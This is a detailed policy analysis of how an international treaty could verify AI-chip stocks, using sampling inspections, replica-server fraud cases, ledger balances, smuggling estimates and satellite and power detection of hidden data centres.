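Three hundred checks will reveal a 1% shortfall at a site of any size. At a site with 100,000 chips, however, 1% is 1,000 chips, enough to complete a forbidden training run in 23 days. Detecting a shortfall of 17 H100s, the smallest covered cluster, would take about 16,200 checks at that site, so sampling can't realistically enforce a threshold that low at large sites.

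Checking more chips also takes much longer. If two inspectors need 15 minutes for each chip, a ten-person team can do 300 checks in 15 hours, but 2,600 checks would take about 16 working days. The checks could also interrupt the operator's work, because 300 randomly chosen chips would be spread over about 270 of the 1,250 servers, and each of those servers might have to stop.

Inspectors can make far fewer checks by sampling the whole national register instead of treating each site separately. Suppose a state declares a million chips at 100 sites of equal size and is missing ten from each. To have a 95% chance of detecting the shortfall at each site, inspectors would need about 259,000 checks. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip across all the sites, they would need only about 3,000, or 30 per site. If they found one, they could then check more chips at that site and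 others.

Baker's formula also includes how often inspectors have to repeat the checks. He estimated that, relative to the size of the world economy, inspecting AI chips would cost less than ten times as much as nuclear inspections, and perhaps the same or less. But he assumed that a serious violation would need at least 10,000 chips for a year. If 1,000 chips for 23 days are enough, inspectors need roughly 160 times as many checks a year for the same stock. For the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, that comes to nearly a million checks a year, compared with the roughly 140,000 items that Baker estimates nuclear inspectors examine. Inspectors would therefore have to rely mainly on seals and cameras between rounds.

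A clean sample means only that a shortfall of the chosen size would probably have shown up, so some chips could still be missing. Honest mistakes can also make a compliant site look suspicious. If 1% of the entries in a register are typing errors or chips that went for repair last week, 300 checks will turn up at least one discrepancy 95% of the time. The INF baseline inspections were partly meant to correct the declared data, and a chip agreement would need a similar period in which states could fix errors without being accused of cheating.

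### Replicas

The sampling arithmetic assumes that inspectors recognise any fake chip they look at. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of replica servers after the real ones had gone to China (Fortune, 2026). The replicas did not work but carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and the defendants allegedly used them to pass an inspection by the US Commerce Department.

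One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors did not charge the company.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend three checks based on the case. Inspectors should compare the credentials of the people they meet with those submitted beforehand, since one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. They should also test whether the equipment works and examine labels and serial-number stickers for tampering.

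If nearly every server in that warehouse was a replica, testing a single one properly would have been enough, while reading the labels on all of them would have found nothing. Weak checks are also a problem at sites that mix real and fake chips. If a check recognises only one fake in ten, a site with 1% fakes looks to inspectors like a site with 0.1%, and the number of checks needed rises from about 300 to about 3,000. It makes sense to spend more time on each chip before adding more chips to the sample.

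Stored servers are the hardest to test because they aren't plugged in. A treaty should probably require storage sites to provide enough power and cooling for inspectors to start any server they choose.

Cameras and staff can also expose a fraud. According to Fortune, prosecutors say that surveillance cameras filmed two people preparing the replicas. Staging thousands of servers takes helpers, who might reveal the fraud. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among its six ways to verify an agreement. It notes that both have precedents and need no new technology, but that their effectiveness depends on how loyal the accomplices are and how well they lie.

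### Checking without a visit

Avellar and Grunewald rate several ways of checking where chips are. They consider a method highly effective if state-linked buyers, companies using shell firms and smuggling brokers would all find it difficult to evade.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | low | not invasive | relatively established |
| On-site inspection | high | invasive | established |
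| Fixed video cameras | medium | relatively invasive, for setup only | relatively established |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | medium | relatively invasive | relatively established |
| Random return requests | high | relatively invasive | novel |
| Location by signal delay | high | not invasive | novel |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgement and are not based on tests. They also apply to smugglers, and some would probably be lower under a treaty, because a government that hides chips also controls the police, the telephone network and the building.

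Inspecting by video is cheaper than travelling to the site, but AI can now generate convincing live video of a server room. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors give unpredictable instructions during a video walkthrough, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. For fixed cameras, they recommend models that carry a cryptographic certificate, each placed within view of another camera so that any tampering is recorded. They also mention a nuclear monitoring system that surrounds guarded items with laser scanners, so a cheat would have to fake the laser readings and the video at the same time.

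In a random return request, inspectors name a chip by its serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby embassy or similar office, where inspectors examine it and send it back. This works well against smuggling across borders, because a chip in another country would have trouble arriving in time. It would be weaker under a treaty, because a state that had moved declared chips to a secret site a few hours' drive away could fetch any of them on request. The test would show that the chip exists and is nearby, but not that it was at its declared address.

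Signal delay has a similar limit. A server at a known location sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after two milliseconds must come from a chip within 200 kilometres. Real networks are slower, so an estimate based on typical network speeds can be wrong if a cheat uses a faster private line. Someone who controls the measuring server can also fake the result. Even without cheating, this method can't distinguish a declared building from an undeclared one across town.

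The method is cheap, though. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s. The method does not work on chips in transit or in boxes. Avellar and Grunewald propose using it as a continuous first check, followed by video and then visits if something looks wrong. In a treaty, it could at least show that chips had not left the country.

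They rate on-site inspection as highly effective, even though the Super Micro indictment describes an inspection that allegedly failed. The rating seems fair for inspections where someone switches on the servers.

### Who inspects

States can inspect each other, as they did under the INF Treaty, or leave inspections to an organisation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, 2026) covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an organisation's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties among several states used an organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time.

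They favour a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty, modelled on the one that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. They argue that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. They also found that organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. For AI, they would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits when it detected anomalies and some routine visits to the largest sites.

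The figures show what states agreed to, which may not be what works best, and a chip agreement could use either model. An agreement that began with the United States and China would fit the two-state pattern, and each side would probably trust its own inspectors most. But American inspectors in a Chinese data centre would see how a rival connects its chips, as would Chinese inspectors in Virginia. Both governments therefore have a reason to prefer outsiders, at least for sites with advanced designs. An international team that includes at least one inspector from the rival state would combine the two models.

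Recruiting inspectors may be easier than Andersson Sundén and colleagues fear. They note that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A treaty body would need a few such engineers to judge how a cluster is being used, but it can train technicians to read serial numbers and run a standard test.

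### What secrecy would change

An operator's most valuable secret is usually its models' weights, the numbers an AI system learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model, and they may fit on a portable drive. Baker, Kulp and colleagues want verification to protect models, data and code from theft, but many of the devices they propose for checking what chips compute do not exist yet or have not been tested under attack. Counting requires much less, because an inspector does not need to know what the chips are computing. Before the test, staff can move the work off a chosen server, clear its memory and remove its storage drives. A cheating operator could swap the chips during that time, so inspectors would have to keep the server in view from the moment they chose it.

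Cloud companies also hold their customers' data, and random selection would keep them from warning customers which servers will stop. They would need spare servers to take over the work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar arrangement for return requests, in which the US government would keep a reserve of chips to lend to owners.

The INF Treaty protected secrets partly through a size rule. Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container, and under any cover, that was at least as large as the listed missiles and equipment, so they had no right to open a filing cabinet. An H100 on a plug-in card is about 27 centimetres long, so the same rule would let inspectors open nearly every cupboard in a data centre. The parties could instead set the limit at the size of a server and accept that someone might keep loose chips in a drawer. That would be tolerable if they were worried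 about thousands of chips, but much less so for 17.

Classified sites are harder to inspect. Baker notes that states accepted inspectors close to sensitive nuclear facilities, and he expects this to be possible for AI too once there are secure ways to inspect chips. At a military data centre, staff could bring the chosen servers to a separate room for testing, but inspectors who never entered the main hall would not know what else was in it.

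Another option is to count chips as they enter and leave the site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Inspectors could count the chips going into a new military data centre in the same way, without seeing inside. At an existing one, they would not know how many chips were already there, so they could track only changes. The host could shut the cluster down once, remove the drives and let inspectors count the chips inside, and afterwards they would count only arrivals and departures. A military that uses the cluster every day might refuse even one shutdown.

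## Comparing the declaration with production, sales and losses

If inspectors find every chip on the register, they know the state holds at least that many. To judge whether it holds more, they need a separate estimate of how many it should have, based on what its factories made, what it bought and sold abroad, and what has broken or been scrapped. Nuclear inspectors call this kind of comparison a material balance.

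### Material balance in nuclear plants

At the end of each accounting period, the operator of a plutonium plant measures everything on site. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the result against the books:

expected stock = opening stock + additions − removals

material unaccounted for = expected stock − measured stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships out 350. It should hold 450 kilograms. If the operator measures 447, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for.

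Those 3 kilograms may still be in the plant, because plutonium sticks to the insides of pipes. Measurement error can also produce a shortfall, so inspectors compare the shortfall with σ, the standard deviation they would expect from measurement error alone. If they raise an alarm whenever the shortfall exceeds 1.65σ, a plant that has diverted nothing will still set off an alarm about 5% of the time. A real diversion has to be about 3.3σ, or 1.65σ above the alarm level, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of catching it.

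In a large plant, measurement error can hide a lot of plutonium. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8 tonnes a year. If the error in a yearly balance has a standard deviation of 1%, or 80 kilograms, the smallest diversion that inspectors would reliably catch is about 260 kilograms. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. In 2003, Japanese officials reported that about 200 kilograms were unaccounted for at the smaller Tokai plant, about 3% of what it had separated in 25 years. They later recalculated and cut the figure to 59 kilograms. IAEA inspectors compensate for the weakness of annual totals by closing the balance more often and by using seals and cameras.

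Chips are easier in one respect, because inspectors count them instead of weighing them. Nuclear inspectors also count some items, such as the sealed fuel assemblies at a power reactor, and there they expect none to be missing. A treaty could reach that standard for chips once the baseline inspection is over. But nobody kept a ledger of each country's chips before then, so the opening balance has to come from estimates, and these have errors much as plutonium measurements do. For a state that should hold a million chips, the 3.3σ rule gives:

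| Standard error in the expected total | Smallest shortfall inspectors would reliably catch |
|---|---|
| 10% | 330,000 chips |
| 1% | 33,000 chips |
| 0.1% | 3,300 chips |

A thousand H100s are enough for a banned run, so a violation could go undetected even if the balance were off by only 0.1%.

A rough comparison is already possible for Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore. According to press reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips, or 37%, unaccounted for. US officials suspect the company of diverting chips to China, but the gap doesn't prove it, and Epoch says it's possible that none of the missing chips went there.

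### The million-chip gap

Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch's data, report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners, counted as a group, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace much of this remainder, which would leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

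Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 20.2 million as chips, but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts cumulative sales by the makers it covers at about 20 million H100-equivalents. It also estimates that Huawei alone sold about 1.25 million chips in 2024 and 2025, more than the 1.12 million they give for all of China. Those Huawei chips equal about 710,000 H100-equivalents, which fits within the 1.12 million.

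Inspectors have to count physical chips, and the same shortfall in H100-equivalents can represent very different numbers of them. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip from late 2024, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and Huawei's older Ascend 910B as about a third of one. A million missing H100-equivalents could therefore be 400,000 B200s or about three million 910Bs. Inspectors should compare the declaration with production, sales and losses separately for each type of chip, which they can do if the register lists types.

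The gap of a million H100-equivalents is also a judgement about what further tracing would achieve, and corrections to the underlying data can be just as large. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, 5% of the estimated world total. Koopmanschap and Barten probably used the corrected figures, since their total matches Epoch's.

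Most of the owners in the "Other" category are probably not hiding. Epoch AI lists dozens of small cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. It works from public sources, and a government that could demand invoices would identify many more owners.

The 20.2 million also appears to be an end-of-2025 figure. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Sales in 2025 came to a little over 10 million H100-equivalents, so the same growth would add about 25 million in 2026 and bring the total to around 45 million. If 5% of that had no known owner, the gap would be over 2 million. But more than half of the stock would be less than a year old, so most of the invoices would be recent.

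### The lines of the ledger

For a single state, the balance has to be:

expected chips = made at home + imported − exported − proven losses

Inspectors would compare the result with the register, after allowing for chips in groups too small to require registration. The entries come from records that vary widely in quality.

| Line | Best record | Who holds it | How good outside estimates are |
|---|---|---|---|
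| Output | production and serial-number files | chip makers and their suppliers | mostly within about 1.5 times either way |
| Exports and imports | customs declarations | governments | partners' figures can differ sixfold |
| First sale | invoices | chip makers, server assemblers | good for the largest companies |
| Resale | contracts, if any | dealers | very poor |
| Smuggling | court files, dealers' accounts | prosecutors, smugglers | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
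| Failures | repair and warranty logs | operators, chip makers | rates differ with the definition |
| Retirements | equipment databases, scrap receipts | operators, recyclers | usually left out |

Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, but outsiders have to estimate the number from its revenue. Epoch takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it between chip types using what executives say on earnings calls, and divides by an estimated price for each type. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly gave figures of 4 million and 3 million for the same period, excluding China. If he was right, Epoch's Blackwell estimate was about 460,000 chips too low, even though Epoch is more confident in its estimates for Nvidia than for any other maker.

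The estimate for Amazon was further off. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs for its own data centres. It based this on evidence about two large sites and guesses about their share of the total. In February, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Google publishes no figures, so Epoch divides what Google pays its design partner Broadcom by an estimated price per chip. For the seventh generation of Google's chips, one research firm estimated a price of $8,000 and Epoch estimated $12,000. The lower price implies 50% more chips for the same money.

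Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Epoch leaves out several chipmakers, including Meta, which said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips. Epoch thinks these chipmakers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but 10% would be about 2 million H100-equivalents.

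A treaty body could check chip designers' records against their suppliers'. Epoch AI already estimates how many advanced wafers and how much packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory each leading designer used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. A designer that understated its output would need TSMC and at least one memory maker to understate their sales to it as well.

**Chinese output.** Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, and that Cambricon, a smaller Beijing company, sold about 135,000 over the two years. Together these chips amount to about 750,000 H100-equivalents. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, possibly because it counted only those made entirely in China. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power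 as Nvidia in 2026.

**Exports and imports.** Exporting and importing countries both keep customs records, so comparing them can reveal omissions. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the difference could have other causes, since countries value goods differently and "servers" include many without AI chips.

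The larger number is China's. Selling chips that fall under US export controls is legal there, so an importer in China has less reason to lie to customs than an exporter in Malaysia. Chinese customs may therefore hold one of the best records of smuggled chips, but Beijing would have to agree to share it.

A chip maker records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The final owner may get the chips later and install them weeks or months after that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but not which country they are in. It also counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic appear to own few of the chips they use.

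These choices suit a study of companies, but the MIRI draft makes the state where the chips are responsible for declaring them. If Microsoft owns a million chips, inspectors need to know how many are in Virginia and how many are in Ireland, which Microsoft could tell them quickly. Unsold stock also needs a line, because Epoch's figures leave out the chips that Nvidia and other makers still hold, and a maker's warehouse would be a convenient place for a state to hide undeclared chips.

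**Resale.** Companies sell used chips, and brokers sell new ones they bought for someone else. Nobody gathers these sales in one place. A resale within one country has little effect on the national total, but any resale can break the link between a serial number and an address. If the last invoice for a batch of 2,000 chips names a broker that closed last year, inspectors have no obvious next step.

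### How many chips reached China illegally

Epoch combined two calculations to estimate that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One estimate starts from chips that went missing outside China. Epoch added up cases from indictments and press investigations and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The alleged Super Micro scheme and Megaspeed make up nearly 90% of that, and neither case had been proved in court when Epoch published its estimate in April 2026. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggled chips come to light (with a range from 10% to 80%). The result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

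The other calculation starts from dealers inside China. Reporters had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch used a range of 38 to 150 for that year. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year each, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The total was about 700,000 chips.

The first calculation depends most on the detection rate, and lowering that rate from 80% to 10% raises the total eightfold. Epoch had little to base the rate on and drew partly on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. The rate for chip smuggling could easily be different.

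Epoch compares two other estimates with its own in H100-equivalents. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Aqib Zakaria made the other for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Smuggled in 2024 | Smuggled in 2025 | Total by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
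| Epoch | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are not fully independent, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the one from CNAS, and Epoch also took its range for sales per dealer from CNAS.

Smuggled chips should not be added to the million-chip gap, because Nvidia originally sold them to someone and they are already in the world total, probably mostly under "Other". Smuggling only changes which country they should be counted in. Adding the central estimate of smuggled chips to the 1.12 million that China obtained legally or made itself gives an expected Chinese stock of about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Uncertainty about smuggling alone gives a range of 1.4 million to 2.7 million.

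If China held 1.8 million chips and declared 1.4 million, American inspectors could not show from these figures that the declaration was false. The undeclared 400,000 would be enough for about fifteen simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each taking 90 days. China could also hold fewer chips than the estimate and have no way to prove that it never received the rest.

### The enforcement fight of November 2026

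Business Standard's *Lutnick stalled Trump's crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that in November Donald Trump authorised, for the third time that year, a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly held it up. Business Today reported that Lutnick opposed the effort and that Trump consulted Elon Musk before approving it.

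Megaspeed was at the centre of the dispute. The Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and employees petitioned for his return.

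Nvidia's records had been available since the investigation began. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. Governments in a chip treaty would also be tempted to delay, since following up a discrepancy in another state's ledger could upset a trade deal or a summit.

The November export rule should improve the records somewhat, because overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba now have to identify their end users. Outsiders can also learn a good deal from existing records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced diverted chips through six months of government records. It counted only chips that the documents named and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

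### Broken and retired chips

The replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite looks low compared with the problems Meta reported from training its Llama 3 model in 2024. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta attributed 148 unexpected interruptions to faulty chips and another 72 to the chips' memory. If each interruption had meant a dead chip, the yearly failure rate would have been about 9%, roughly 20 times the cited rate.

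Both figures can be right, because many chips that stop a training run work again after a restart or a repair. The lower rate is the relevant one for a ledger, because a fault matters there only if the chip leaves the stock for good. Even then, an engineer might salvage usable parts from it. Nvidia sold most of these chips recently, so the rate may change as they age.

Retirement is different, because a retired chip usually still works. When a cloud company replaces its A100s, it may sell them to a smaller company, put them in a warehouse or pay a recycler to take them. Epoch expects chips to last three to six years but does not subtract retirements from its sales totals, arguing that the effect is small because most chips are new. A treaty body should not subtract them either, since someone else can still train a model on a retired chip.

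### A million chips, 5% of them broken

Suppose sales records show 1,000,000 chips going to a state. The state declares 950,000 working chips and says the other 50,000 have broken. If those 50,000 are actually working H100s, running them at half speed could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours, or 10²⁶ in about 46 days.

The state's claim of 50,000 lost chips looks too high but is not absurd. If the chips have been in service for two years on average, a replacement rate of 0.45% a year would mean about 9,000 losses, less than a fifth of the claim. The state's engineers could point to Meta's experience and say that their chips ran harder, in hotter buildings or with poorer maintenance. Statistics alone can't settle this, so the state has to show what happened to the chips.

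Say it has 30,000 of them in a storeroom, returned 12,000 to the manufacturer under warranty, and sold or gave 8,000 to scrap dealers.

Inspectors can check that the 30,000 chips are real, do not work, and have serial numbers that match the sales records. As at a declared site, thoroughly checking about 300 of them would probably reveal a problem if 1% of the 30,000 were replicas or still worked.

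For the 12,000, inspectors can ask the manufacturer for its returns records. If the manufacturer is in another country, as Nvidia would be for a Chinese owner, the state does not control that evidence. Nvidia is unlikely to have returns records for smuggled chips, though, because their owners would have to reveal themselves to claim the warranty.

The 8,000 reportedly scrapped chips are the main difficulty. A scrap dealer's receipt shows that someone handed over boxes, but the dealer may have resold working chips. Inspectors checking years later would have nothing to examine. Iraq was in a similar position in the 1990s, when it could not document weapons it said it had destroyed. Inspectors can't ignore 8,000 H100s, which could finish a banned training run in about three days, but an honest state may have no other evidence.

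An allowance for normal chip failures would let a state hide working chips. If the parties agreed on a failure rate of 0.45% a year and required proof only for losses above it, a state with a million chips could write off 4,500 a year without evidence, and all of them could be working chips.

It would be safer to keep counting every chip as held until someone proves otherwise, as the MIRI draft does with broken chips. If the treaty capped each state's stock, the 8,000 chips would use up part of the state's allowance. This rule is harsh on a state whose companies kept poor records before anyone asked for good ones, but it gives owners a reason to keep broken chips rather than discard them. A government that expects to join a treaty could tell its companies to start keeping them now, which would take some storage space.

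After the treaty takes effect, the rule can be simpler. Operators would keep each broken chip until an inspector has recorded it, and a receipt alone would not be enough to remove a chip from the ledger. At a failure rate of 0.45% a year, about 90 of every million chips would fail each week.

### Counting at the factory gate

A reconstructed ledger also becomes less accurate over time if inspectors keep estimating new supply. Suppose a state adds a million chips a year and inspectors estimate each year's supply with a standard error of 5%, or 50,000 chips. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is 100,000 chips after four years. If each year's estimate is 50,000 chips too low, the total is 200,000 too low after four years. Counting new chips as they leave the factory stops the error from growing and leaves the opening balance as the only large uncertainty.

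The INF Treaty handled new missiles this way. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had very similar first stages, so an SS-20 might have been shipped out as an SS-25. American inspectors at the gate measured vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20, used an X-ray scanner on missile shipments, and could have a few canisters opened each year. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Both operations lasted until 2001.

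The best place to count chips is probably the exit of the packaging plant, where workers join the processor to its memory to make a finished component. Before that stage, inspectors could count only wafers, and the number of good chips on a wafer varies. They would still need to monitor what leaves the wafer factories, because a company can package chips elsewhere. Huawei, for example, relied on processor dies from TSMC for its Ascend chips until the United States tightened its export controls.

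Inspectors need to check rejects as carefully as finished chips. If a plant packages a million good chips and falsely reports 5% of them as defective, 50,000 working chips can leave with the scrap. Inspectors would have to treat every reject as a working chip until they see it destroyed.

The numbers are far larger than at Votkinsk. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly 9,000 a day. Inspectors could not examine each one by hand, so they would have to rely on machines to read every serial number on the line. They would also have to check those machines and compare randomly chosen chips with the file.

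A state is unlikely to get around the gates with a secret factory, since Koopmanschap and Barten expect that one could not produce frontier chips today. Agreeing on who inspects the plants looks harder. China does not recognise the government of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips, and Taiwan would have strong reasons to refuse Chinese inspectors. The United States would want equal access to the Chinese plants that make Huawei's chips. Neutral inspectors might be acceptable in both Taiwan and China.

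Inspectors should check that each serial number leaving a factory later appears in the register of a declared site. They should ask about any still missing after an agreed period, perhaps 90 days, since chips can take months to reach a data centre and start work. A state could not replace its hidden chips from monitored factories, so those chips would gradually break down or become obsolete, though it might preserve them for much longer by keeping them unplugged.

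## Looking for chips that were never declared

The ledger can suggest that a state is hiding several hundred thousand chips, but not where they are. To find them, other governments have to look for traces such as heat, power lines, building permits and people who worked at the site. Nearly all of these traces are harder to detect at smaller sites, and chips that have not been plugged in leave very few.

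### Cooling equipment in satellite images

A server turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and the equipment that gets rid of the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what this equipment would look like at three sizes of site, assuming about a kilowatt per H100.

| H100-equivalents on site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Other places with similar equipment |
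|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, long boxes on a roof or pad | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | a few ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

They conclude that sites of 10,000 chips are mostly detectable and that detection gets much harder below that. A site of 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside. Scher (2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*) knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s. The MIRI draft lets people keep clusters twice that size unregistered.

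A cooling tower alone is weak evidence of undeclared chips. In the US, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. The country has nearly six million commercial buildings, so that is well over 100,000 buildings with towers. A 10,000-chip site would stand out because it has a large array of towers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. An operator could remove this mismatch by putting the same chips in a corner of a big factory.

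The 10-megawatt limit is based on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centres or something else. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

Missing all four small sites is weak evidence about how well the program finds such sites. A program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The perfect score on large sites is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. If there were 20, a program that normally misses one in seven would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all. They also give no false alarm rate, which matters a great deal in a nationwide search. A program that wrongly flagged one building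 in a thousand would flag about 6,000 in the United States. They acknowledge that their size limit comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Satellites detect a site by its power use, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts one Google data centre in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028. At the 2028 ratio, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, so a site below the detection limit could hold more computing power each year.

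### Electricity records

A data centre draws power at nearly the same rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use less when they are empty. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out in a utility's records, but so do the loads of paper mills, smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of about 10,300 megawatts. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They probably missed some data centres in China and some that companies run for themselves.

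Searching for unusual loads would therefore give inspectors a list of places to visit. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. Ordinary data centres are harder to rule out because they have the same cooling and flat load as AI sites, and a state could fill one hall of a large data centre with H100s. Inspectors would probably need a right to enter data centres with no declared AI chips.

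Utility records also belong to the country under suspicion. Analysts outside the country can look for the transmission lines a very large site needs, which are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellites could see the digging. But a state can generate the power on site, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider fairly easy at any size. On-site generators may also attract less attention as more data centres build their own. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much electricity.

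Combining power data with overhead images works better than using either alone. For example, a site that looks like a warehouse may draw far more electricity than a warehouse should.

### Permits and purchases

Epoch AI finds many sites in documents, then uses satellite images to confirm what is there. Some sites are so obscure that no document mentions them, Epoch says in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It adds that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. This 100-megawatt threshold is ten times Clymer's limit, probably because his program only had to judge pictures he gave it, while Epoch has to find the sites first.

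Governments can search better at home, where they can make companies report, go through distributors' sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain records as very useful to foreign verifiers as well, even for clusters of 16 H100s. That rating looks generous, because foreign verifiers might see only the records that the suspected state hands over, and a government building a secret site can issue its own permits or do without them.

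### Sites that a state builds to stay hidden

All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They call this range very uncertain.

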